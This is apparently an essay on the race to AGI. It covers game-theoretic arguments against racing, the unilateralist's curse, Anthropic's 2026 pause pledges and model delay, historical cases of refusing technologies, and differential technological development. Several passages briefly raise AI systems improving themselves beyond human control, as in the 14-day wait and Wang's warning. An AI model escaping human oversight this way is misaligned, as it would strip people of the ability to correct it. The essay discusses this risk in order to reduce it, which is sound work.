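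Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Someone who favours a race to AGI will avoid rules that slow their own country's developers and will try to slow everyone else's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this is bad policy even if much of the racers' worldview is correct, and even for a country that cares only about itself. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

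### Grace's case for slowing down

The best-known version of the argument against racing is in Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace had noticed that people who thought AI might kill everyone would spend 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious.

She compared three games. In an ordinary arms race, a country loses 1 unit by building weapons and takes 10 from its neighbour if it has more of them, so building is always the better choice. In a "suicide race", everyone loses everything as soon as anyone builds, so no sane player would build. The third game falls between these, with an even chance of doom if anybody builds. A player who builds alone gets −1 on average, and a player left behind gets −10. If both build, each gets −6, and if neither does, each gets 0, so each player does best by making the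 same choice as the other.

Grace also thought people had too narrow an idea of coordination. People around the world avoid eating sand without a treaty, because almost nobody wants to eat it. If building superintelligence is nearly certain to kill the builder, spreading accurate information could prevent much of what people expect inspectors to prevent. Governments might also copy each other's caution without any central agreement. And if the United States would slow down were it not for China, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

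Grace's most surprising example has a risk of only 7 per cent that an unaligned AI causes doom, plus another 7 per cent that it locks in a mediocre future. The rival spends everything on speed and is slightly more likely to misuse a victory. Even so, the best course under her assumptions is to work on safety and let the rival win. She assumed that half the benefit of one side's safety work also reaches the other, so the work makes the rival safer, and losing to a safer rival is better than winning recklessly. She cautioned that her models probably weren't very good and that the answer was sensitive to many plausible inputs.

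The advantage of going slowly disappears if a rival ignores another developer's safety research, or if that research works only on the system it was designed for. Someone who thinks the rival's values are monstrous will also want to win more strongly than Grace's example assumes.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) addresses the objection that the companies say they are racing, and plainly are. Grace replies that going fast isn't clearly good for them, even selfishly. The Trojans were also keen to bring the horse inside. People can compete fiercely for a prize that will ruin whoever gets it, so their competition is weak evidence about what the prize is worth.

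### Disagreement and the unilateralist's curse

The harder objection is that developers disagree about the risk. Grace accepted that her case would be more complicated if developers were confident that they wouldn't destroy the world. She doubted that anyone responsible could be that confident, since the median machine learning researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. But in the example with a 13 per cent threshold, a developer who accepted that estimate would still build.

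A developer may also believe that the risk depends on who is building. Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Suppose two developers each put the risk at 5 per cent if they build AI themselves and 20 per cent if the other does. Each thinks it could safely build alone but fears the other doing so. Both will behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if an impartial observer would put the risk at 20 per cent for both and tell them to stop. Sharing information about the danger won't help much, because each can agree that AI is dangerous in the other's hands.

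When each developer decides for itself, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this leads to too much action even among people who want only the common good. Suppose ten actors could each release a technology that would in fact do more harm than good. Each has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging it and going ahead:

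1. Each actor correctly holds back with probability 0.95.
2. If their mistakes are independent, all ten hold back with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60.
3. So the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

If *N* actors each have an independent probability *p* of going ahead by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 5 per cent, this chance is about 14 per cent for three actors, 40 per cent for ten and 64 per cent for twenty. If one of the ten promises never to go ahead, the chance falls only from 40 per cent to 37.

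Nobody in the example is greedy or biased. The ten may judge very well on average, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which in a large group is likely to be too high. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overvalued the goods. In 1859, Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, released a few European rabbits because he thought they could do little harm. One release was enough, even though many other people could have released rabbits and hadn't.

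Bostrom and colleagues also give the example of Joseph Rotblat, who later left the bomb project. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and decided to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that others were doing similar experiments, and some of them may have kept quiet for the same reason. When war came, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic project. Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to say whether he was wrong to tell them.

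Unlike the ten actors, AI developers read the same research and hire from the same laboratories, so their mistakes are probably not independent. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance that at least one goes ahead would be 5 per cent, not 40. But they also stand to make a great deal of money, which could easily push each one's chance of misjudging well above 5 per cent. If that chance were 20 per cent, the chance that at least one of three independent developers goes ahead would be about 49 per cent.

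Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone. People could share their evidence and decide together. If they can't, each can estimate the initiative's likely value given that everybody else has declined, which doesn't require talking to the others. Suppose a project's value is as likely to be positive as negative, and actors' estimates are off by about as much as projects usually vary in value. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its own estimate is above 0.54 times that usual variation, and with four, only if it is above 1 times that variation.

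*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore argues that the unilateralist's curse does not afflict every group of independent actors, because people who allow for it largely escape it. This is a fair correction, but it helps little in a race, where allowing for the curse means giving more weight to competitors' judgement. A chief executive who believes that rivals are careless is unlikely to treat their caution as evidence of danger.

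*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the principle, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. People who acted without general consent have often turned out to be right, and a rule of conformity would have held them back. The objection is strongest for actions that people can undo. If a scientist publishes an unpopular theory and is wrong, others can refute it. Nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone, and the historical record can't include such a case because nobody would be left to record it.

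The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse. When a proposal needs everyone's agreement, the party most pessimistic about it can block it, as when one permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. A treaty against superintelligence that needed every country's signature could fail this way. Disagreement about the odds makes it likely that someone will build superintelligence, and it could also make it likely that someone will refuse to stop.

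### Pledges to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. Another of its pledges was to slow down only if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, describes that pledge as one that "never has to be kept".

The criticism is right if at least one rival is sure to refuse. But in an assurance game, it makes sense for a company to promise to stop if the others stop. The promise doesn't commit it to stopping alone, and if all the others promise the same, each has the assurance it needs to stop. An unconditional pledge is nobler but harder to keep, because the company would have to honour it even while a competitor took its customers. However, a single optimistic developer that refuses to stop can release all the others from a conditional pledge.

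In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the industry to slow down. He later summarised its proposal as three steps: companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have; democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI; and the United States would seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. A company can take only the first step by itself, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. Staff at the leading laboratories signed an open letter with a similar title, "Pacing the Frontier".

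Amodei thinks a company can change its rivals' behaviour without stopping. He describes a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure leads others to copy it. When recruits join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Such a race would improve the odds in Armstrong and colleagues' model if it reduced what teams give up for safety or made them compete for a reputation for it.

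Amodei admits that leading the field gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds the field up. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks Anthropic induces its rivals both to improve their safety and to race harder towards superintelligence (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). He considers this a bad trade because he thinks the standards at the "top" are still far too low. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can lead by example from second place, which weakens the case for trying to be first.

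### The November delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model. It had put off pretraining from November to January because its security and alignment didn't meet a new, higher standard. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that, besides delaying the model, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company postponed the general release of some advanced models and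 limited the internal use of one while testing continued.

Anthropic also began experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable successors. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one, and thereby avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. Amodei wants a law that would require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

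Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. A delay may also mean losing more progress than it once did. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimated, a six-week delay now would lose as much progress as a delay of about twelve weeks at the old pace. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, and that Amodei expected these to make up for some, but not all, of the delay.

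Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, 11 days after the company joined the stock market, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. This is weak evidence that restraint has no commercial downside. Tech Trenches points out that an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that same day, which forced some funds to buy. The company had also told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in a filing on 26 October, so part of the news was old. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He had earlier estimated that holding back a model called Mythos from February to June probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months.

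Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling new products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which the company had once counted as its closest ally. Delaying one training run is easier when previous models still bring in money, so the November delay was a mild test of how much a company will give up.

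It is important that rivals can believe Anthropic's delay is real. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. It accepts that the schedule changed in some way, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a competitor deciding whether to slow down would also want to know that the delay is still continuing. Evaluators working inside Anthropic could tell competitors this, if their agreement allowed it and competitors trusted them.

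This is compatible with the finding that knowledge makes races more dangerous, because the two kinds of knowledge are different. A rival who learns how capable Anthropic's models are may cut corners to catch up, whereas one who learns only that Anthropic has stopped a training run has less reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warned that secrecy about capabilities can get in the way of trust, but an evaluator could confirm that a company is keeping its promise without revealing what its models can do. METR's finding about Anthropic's speed was the more dangerous kind of information, though it may also have persuaded some people that a slowdown was urgent.

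Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. The last came out on 18 November, and Google claimed it ranked first on an index of coding agents. Google released these models before the essay and must have planned them earlier still, so they don't show that it rejected Anthropic's example. OpenAI had paused some of its own training during the year, and it answered the essay within hours with its proposed capability limits. That is a sign of interest, but a company gives up much less by proposing limits than by accepting a delay. Amodei doesn't expect example alone to be enough. According to UA.News, he wrote that the only way to ensure companies comply widely is to put the rules into law.

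## Whether technologies can be refused: the claim and the record

Amodei wants the law to make every leading developer slow down. Many people think laws can change only who builds a technology and when, because someone will eventually build anything that is possible and useful. If they are right, pledges and treaties can only delay superintelligence, and a permanent ban is a waste of effort.

### Does technology drive history?

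Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. The best evidence for this view is that inventors often reach the same idea independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so telephones would probably have appeared at about that time even without Bell.

Other inventions came strangely late. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives examples in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up a loom, appeared in 1733, some five thousand years after people began weaving. In England, investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

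Both kinds of example can be typical. *Are Technologies Inevitable*, an outline of the arguments on each side, suggests that people explore a vast range of possible technologies haphazardly, so an early lead can decide which ones they develop. But if only a few of those technologies are useful, inventors may reach the same ones by many routes. Accident could then explain why today's AI uses neural networks, but that would be little reason to think AI would otherwise never have arrived.

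The historian Thomas Hughes thought that a society can steer a young technology fairly easily, but that the technology becomes harder to redirect as money, careers and institutions grow up around it. He called this technological momentum. If he was right, people who want to refuse a technology should do it early.

### Bostrom's claim about profitable technologies

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it is "probably impossible" to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Nielsen quotes the passage in full and criticises it in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024).

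Bostrom attached conditions that people who repeat the claim often drop. He was writing about a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, and he thought a ban would be especially hard to enforce completely for technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories. He allowed that an imperfectly enforced ban might be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but he thought a single breach could be fatal with tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild.

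A ban on superintelligence would be easier to enforce than the bans Bostrom thought hardest, because superintelligence needs large data centres. But a single breach might be enough to cause a disaster.

Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismisses partial bans too quickly, since an imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as a lock is worth having even if it won't stop a determined burglar. He also denies that commercial potential is a fixed property of a technology. Opponents of nuclear power seem to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of reactor by making them too expensive to develop, without getting a law against them. If someone defended Bostrom by saying that a reactor nobody can build at a profit has no large commercial potential, his claim would become close to a tautology, that nobody can stop a technology that stays profitable despite every attempt to stop it.

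Laws and public feeling could reduce the commercial potential of superintelligence too. A company that could never sell access to a superintelligence would have much less reason to build one. These limits would do less to discourage a government that wanted one for its army.

In *Existential Risks*, the paper that contains the passage, Bostrom recommended moving security policy away from national strength and towards an international system able to prevent arms races, so he did not conclude that countries should give up on restraint.

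### A conjecture without a date

Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) stated a bolder idea, the technological completion conjecture, which he repeated in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The conjecture is that if research and development never come to a general halt, people will eventually gain every important capability that some possible technology could give them.

He argues that neglect rarely lasts. Researchers who ignore one technology may reach the same capability through another, or general progress may make the neglected technology so easy that a tiny effort is enough. For example, an international project took about 13 years and billions of dollars to read the first human genome, but a single laboratory can now read one in days for about the price of a laptop.

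People who want to forgo superintelligence can accept much of this. Bostrom points out that obtaining a capability does not mean using it. The conjecture also applies only if research in general continues. Most importantly, it does not specify when a capability will be obtained. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody breaks a refusal. Over unlimited time, somebody is bound to break it, as Bostrom expects. But the average wait is a hundred years, and the refusal has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting for fifty. If the yearly chance is 5 per cent, the refusal's chance of lasting fifty years falls to about 8 per cent. The conjecture is compatible with both figures, so it is not evidence that a fifty-year refusal is unrealistic.

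It is a more serious problem for a permanent ban, because the yearly chance of a breach will rise if the technology keeps getting easier to build and enforcement doesn't keep up. But the conjecture can't prove that a permanent ban must fail. Bostrom says the conjecture would be false if research continued but people never developed some technology that was possible and would give an important capability. A successful permanent ban would have that result, so anyone who cites the conjecture against such a ban is assuming the point in dispute.

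In a shorter article with the same title, Bostrom explains why countries have struggled to opt out of technology in general. When one country or culture stopped its own growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. A world with a single top authority, which he calls a singleton, would have no such competitors. Japan shows how much competitors matter. Maas cites a 250-year firearms ban by its Tokugawa rulers, though historians dispute how strict it was. Japan was largely at peace and had little contact with foreign powers for most of that time, until American warships arrived in 1853.

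### Six attempts at refusal

The best-known cases differ in who gave the technology up, how much they wanted it and how easily anyone could catch a cheat.

| Technology | Who gave it up | Temptation | How outsiders could detect cheating | How long the refusal has held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | The United States in 1969, then most countries by treaty | Moderate for countries with nuclear weapons | With difficulty, since the treaty has no inspectors | 57 years for the United States; the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
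| Some experiments with recombinant DNA | Molecular biologists worldwide | High | Through colleagues, journals and funders | About seven months, until a conference replaced it with rules |
| Cloning a human baby | Dozens of countries and most scientists | Low | By testing the child's DNA | Nearly 30 years |
| Editing genes that children inherit | Many countries and most scientists | Fairly high | Usually only after a birth | Three years from a 2015 declaration to the first known breach |
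| Nuclear weapons | Most countries able to build them | High for countries with armed enemies | Through inspections and satellites | Since a 1970 treaty, though four countries outside it now have nuclear weapons |
| Mirror bacteria | Many of the scientists closest to the work | Low so far | No dedicated system exists | Since December 2024 |

### Biological and nuclear weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, after 26 years. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had argued that it was foolish to pioneer a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. Joy found Meselson's argument the most useful part of the story.

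The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to every country that joined, but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from the plant, but outsiders had little solid evidence about the wider programme until a senior scientist defected from it in 1989. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

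Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind when he toured their disused plants in 1991. If other Soviet officials also thought the Americans were cheating, the American refusal gave them no reason to stop. Even if they had trusted the Americans, they might have continued, because they would have seen a chance to get ahead.

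The United States kept to its decision throughout. It could do so because its nuclear weapons would still deter a Soviet germ attack. A country that gave up superintelligence might have no comparable deterrent if a rival built it in secret.

Governments found nuclear weapons much more tempting. President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but nine have them today. Verfassungsblog reports that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Many other countries accepted the protection of a nuclear ally. Inspectors helped because making the explosive material takes large plants, but they missed most of Iraq's programme until after the 1991 Gulf War.

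*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop an existing one from spreading. Once a technology exists, other countries can copy the designs, hire people with the skills and see that the benefits are real. Nuclear controls were an attempt to contain a technology that already existed, yet nuclear weapons spread far less than Kennedy feared. This is encouraging for anyone trying to prevent superintelligence, which nobody has built yet.

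But those controls only limited how many countries had the bomb and didn't prevent it from being built. They can count as a success even though nine countries have the bomb. Anyone who thinks building a superintelligence is equivalent to setting off a bomb would consider similar controls a failure if even one superintelligence were built.

The nuclear powers have also declined to build some weapons. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, had plans for a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Nobody built it, but this is weak evidence of self-restraint because it is hard to think of a target that would need so large a bomb.

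### What biologists gave up

In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources. One kind would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments.

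The request was easier to accept because Berg was asking his colleagues to postpone the work, not to give it up. It also helped that there were few of them, and that most worked in universities and relied on the same journals and public funders. The first company built on the technique, Genentech, was not founded until 1976. AI now looks more like genetic engineering after 1976 than before, since companies do most of the leading work.

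The experiments also turned out to be much safer than Berg had feared, and regulators relaxed the rules within a few years. By 1978, scientists had used recombinant bacteria to make human insulin. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for a moratorium, but it is also a reason to be wary of permanent bans based on early fears.

Human cloning is closer to a true relinquishment. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, and dozens of countries later banned cloning babies. A company linked to a UFO religion claimed to have cloned a girl in 2002 but never offered proof. Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method in 2018, so the basic technique works in primates, but no human case has yet been confirmed. Few people wanted to try cloning a baby. Dolly was the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts, so early attempts in humans would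 probably have caused many miscarriages and sick babies, and infertile couples already had other treatments.

Editing an embryo's genes is more tempting, because it could spare a family an inherited disease. The organisers of a 2015 summit declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until there was evidence of safety and broad public agreement. Three years later, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, revealed that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several scientists abroad had known something of his plans, but none raised a public alarm. A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years.

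No other scientist has publicly followed his example, so the norm has held. It is still under pressure, and in 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing. He Jiankui's experiment seriously wronged three children (the third was born later), but others could still tighten the rules afterwards. The people most afraid of superintelligence do not expect to have that chance after a first breach.

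Mirror life is the closest parallel to superintelligence. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from one of two mirror-image forms of amino acids, and a mirror bacterium would use the other. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such a bacterium, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. They argued that nobody should create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that aim.

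As of late 2026, no laboratory is known to have made a mirror bacterium. But the scientists who gave the warning thought it would take at least ten years, so nobody has yet had the chance to break the refusal. The steps leading up to a mirror bacterium will test the refusal sooner. Mirror-image molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and researchers disagree about whether to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. It would help produce those drugs but also bring a mirror bacterium closer.

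### Counting what never happened

A sample of six cases can be chosen to suit an argument. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, thinks attempts to restrict knowledge or ban lines of research have a "pretty patchy track record", though it concedes that the claim needs more evidence. Maas has tried to widen the sample. His survey includes nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive "death dust", weather weapons and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. It also covers an earlier attempt at AI, a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think", which the American military research agency DARPA cut off in the early 1990s. Maas has described a list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper study.

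Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens. The weapons that arms control failed to stop are well known, but those that were never built get little attention. When historians do notice a cancelled project, they may assume that it could never have worked and that its sponsors would have raced to finish it if it had been feasible. That is sometimes true, but Maas finds that other projects ended because of political infighting or instability, and a few because decision-makers were worried about risks, treaties or public opinion.

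The list could also overstate how often technologies have been refused. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time were heavy and soon ran down, so buyers may simply have chosen the better car rather than refused a technology. Some apparent refusals are frauds that nobody has yet discovered. In 1978, an observer relying on the public record would have counted the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons, although it was secretly still developing them.

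Nobody knows how many dangerous and tempting technologies there have been, so 160 refusals could be a large or tiny share of them. The list is good evidence that people can refuse technologies they could have built, but it doesn't show how often they succeed when they try.

AI Impacts, a research group co-founded by Katja Grace, uses a narrower definition that excludes most of the doubtful cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on other people. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three:

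- Geoengineering here means cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values it at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Scientists and environmental groups have blocked even small experiments.
- Nuclear power could have saved some countries billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. Italy banned it, and American regulation made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
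- In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethics boards rarely allow them, and nobody ran one for covid until ordinary trials had already proved several vaccines.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from the three cases, some of which it calls speculative. Regulators get the blame if they approve something harmful, but little credit if they approve something good, so they tend to refuse. A refusal can also sustain itself. Because countries built few reactors, engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply, and the high price then put off new buyers. Opponents of geoengineering object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they also oppose the experiments needed to show this.

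The main reason to doubt these studies, according to AI Impacts itself, is that a technology can be worth a trillion dollars to the world and much less to whoever decides whether to pursue it. Pfizer could not have collected the value of every life that an earlier vaccine would have saved. So the incentive people resisted may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create, and Microsoft had already invested $10 billion in OpenAI when AI Impacts was writing.

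The geoengineering case also shows how quickly a taboo can fail. Scientists mostly avoided the subject until 2006, when a prominent figure in the field discussed it openly. That was enough to make the research acceptable. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold, though experiments remained rare.

### How superintelligence compares

Building superintelligence takes scarce equipment that few organisations can get, at least for now, and the same kind of scarcity did most to make nuclear controls work. Nielsen gives the example of ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. People in the industry told him its lead is surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks catching up might take well over a decade. However, AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas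 anyone who starts building a nuclear power station in the United States will soon be noticed.

Like mirror life, dangerous AI is a threat to its own makers, whereas in the cases AI Impacts studied the harm would fall on other people. A developer who believed the warnings could therefore refuse to build it out of self-interest alone, but many developers don't believe them.

A technology is easier to refuse when it has a substitute. The United States could give up germ weapons because it had nuclear ones, and couples who could not have a clone could have a baby in other ways. Narrower AI might substitute for more general systems. Someone who wants a cure for Parkinson's disease needs a system that is very good at biology, not necessarily one that outperforms people at everything. Narrower AI would satisfy patients more easily than military leaders, who want whatever their opponents might have.

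AI is also harder to refuse because it earns money during development. Maas notes that restraint was easier when a technology needed a long programme with an uncertain reward and nothing to sell in the meantime. A half-developed cloning method earns nothing, whereas AI companies sell each model while they work on the next. They have also attracted the money and careers that Hughes thought give a technology momentum. Geoengineering's opponents and the mirror-life scientists acted before their fields had become industries. Superintelligence has not been built yet, but refusing it now would mean stopping an established industry.

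The most serious difference between AI and the technologies refused in the past is how many violations of a ban the world could survive. Two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a rule that stops most of them prevents most of the harm. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, in which case even a rule as effective as those on nuclear power would not be enough. In nearly every lasting refusal on record, either there were exceptions or people had little temptation to break it. The record therefore gives some support to a long moratorium while the hardware remains scarce, but very little to the expectation that a permanent ban would never be broken.

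Beliefs about inevitability also affect the outcome. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who point out that influential people's belief in determinism has consequences even if technology does not drive history. A chief executive who is sure that superintelligence is coming will try to build it first, and his rivals will see his effort as proof that he is right.

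That gives some weight to Alexandr Wang's call in November 2026 for the industry to question whether superintelligence is inevitable. He runs Meta's effort to build it, so he has more reason than most to treat it as inevitable. According to Common Dreams, he wrote the post after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with the help of the company's model. Nobody had verified the proof. Wang warned that future models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human control, and he rejected a "handover" of society to AI.

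But he also wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", and he did not propose that anyone refuse to build it. He wanted companies to leave the "default path" and build technology that gives people more control over their lives. Will Fithian, the statistician who complained that Wang had promised nothing on Meta's behalf, thought the obvious alternative was to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China so that the halt would apply there too.

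## How differential technological development works

Bostrom doubted that people could prevent a profitable technology, but he thought they could change when it arrives and what else exists by then. In *Existential Risks*, he called this differential technological development and defined it as trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

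Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* turned the definition into a principle. As quoted in *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea, the principle is to slow "dangerous and harmful technologies, especially ones that raise the level of existential risk", and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or from other technologies. It applies more clearly to research than the 2002 definition did, because it refers to developing technologies rather than implementing them.

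### Why the order matters

Bostrom's first example was nanotechnology. He wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many countries had them, because a technology is extremely hard to contain once many people share it. In biology, he wanted to speed up vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

Someone can believe that every feasible technology will eventually arrive and still accept differential technological development. When a policymaker proposes cutting funding for a risky field, Bostrom expects its researchers to object that somebody else will do the work anyway. He points out that researchers almost never make this argument against a funding increase, although taxpayers could save their money if it were true. Researchers may be biased towards their own funding. But a country might also reason that the harm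 will come whatever it does, so it may as well get the benefits of being first. Bostrom answers that funding can still change when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances.

Speeding up all technology equally would leave dangers and protections in the same order. The AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. He thinks the nineteenth century would be more fun, but in the long run the same things would happen a hundred years sooner.

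In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives an example of a better order for developing technologies. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and he thinks that if they had come first, the New World would have escaped its massive pandemics. That is too confident, because a protective technology also has to reach the people in danger, and those who had the vaccines would have had to share them with the people they were conquering.

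Changing the order in which technologies are developed can require as much force as a ban. In 2002, Bostrom imagined that one laboratory had built an assembler, that others were close behind, and that destructive replicators were much easier to make than defences against them. He would have restricted and monitored the use of assemblers until the defences were ready, rather than banning them. Countries that refused to join would face pressure and, as a last resort, military attack. This arrangement would need inspectors and punishments much like those of a ban, but its main advantage is that it could end once the defences were ready.

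### Four steps

To apply the principle, people have to do four things:

1. Work out which technologies raise a risk and which lower it.
2. Forecast which will arrive first.
3. Move money, people, publication rules or regulation to change the order.
4. Check whether the order has changed.

Sandberg's clearest example is encryption. A powerful enough quantum computer could break most of the codes that protect messages and bank accounts, so cryptographers have designed new ones to resist it. The protective technology is easy to tell from the dangerous one because the new codes do little except keep information secret.

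Nobody knows when a computer that can break the old codes will exist, but the new codes have to be in use well before then, because a spy can record a message today and decrypt it later. If a secret must last 15 years and replacing the old codes takes 10, the work has to start at least 25 years before the computer arrives.

The American standards agency NIST opened a public competition for new codes in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. In October 2025, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported that the new encryption protected more than half of the traffic it handled from human users. So far the protection is ahead of the threat. But most of the new standards use lattices, the same mathematics as the codes targeted by Anthropic's theoretical attack, so the protection could be weaker than people thought even if it arrives on time.

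It is often less obvious whether a technology is dangerous or protective. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to stop him from publishing, and American engineers translated his book and used it to design stealth bombers. Nielsen gives the example of Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield, which sounds purely defensive. Many analysts thought it would make nuclear war more likely, because a country that feared retaliation less might be more willing to strike first.

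Sandberg thinks people can predict a technology's effects better when the risk follows from its defining feature. Long before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell it would be more destructive than a chemical one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. It is hardest when a technology has many uses, which makes AI hard to classify.

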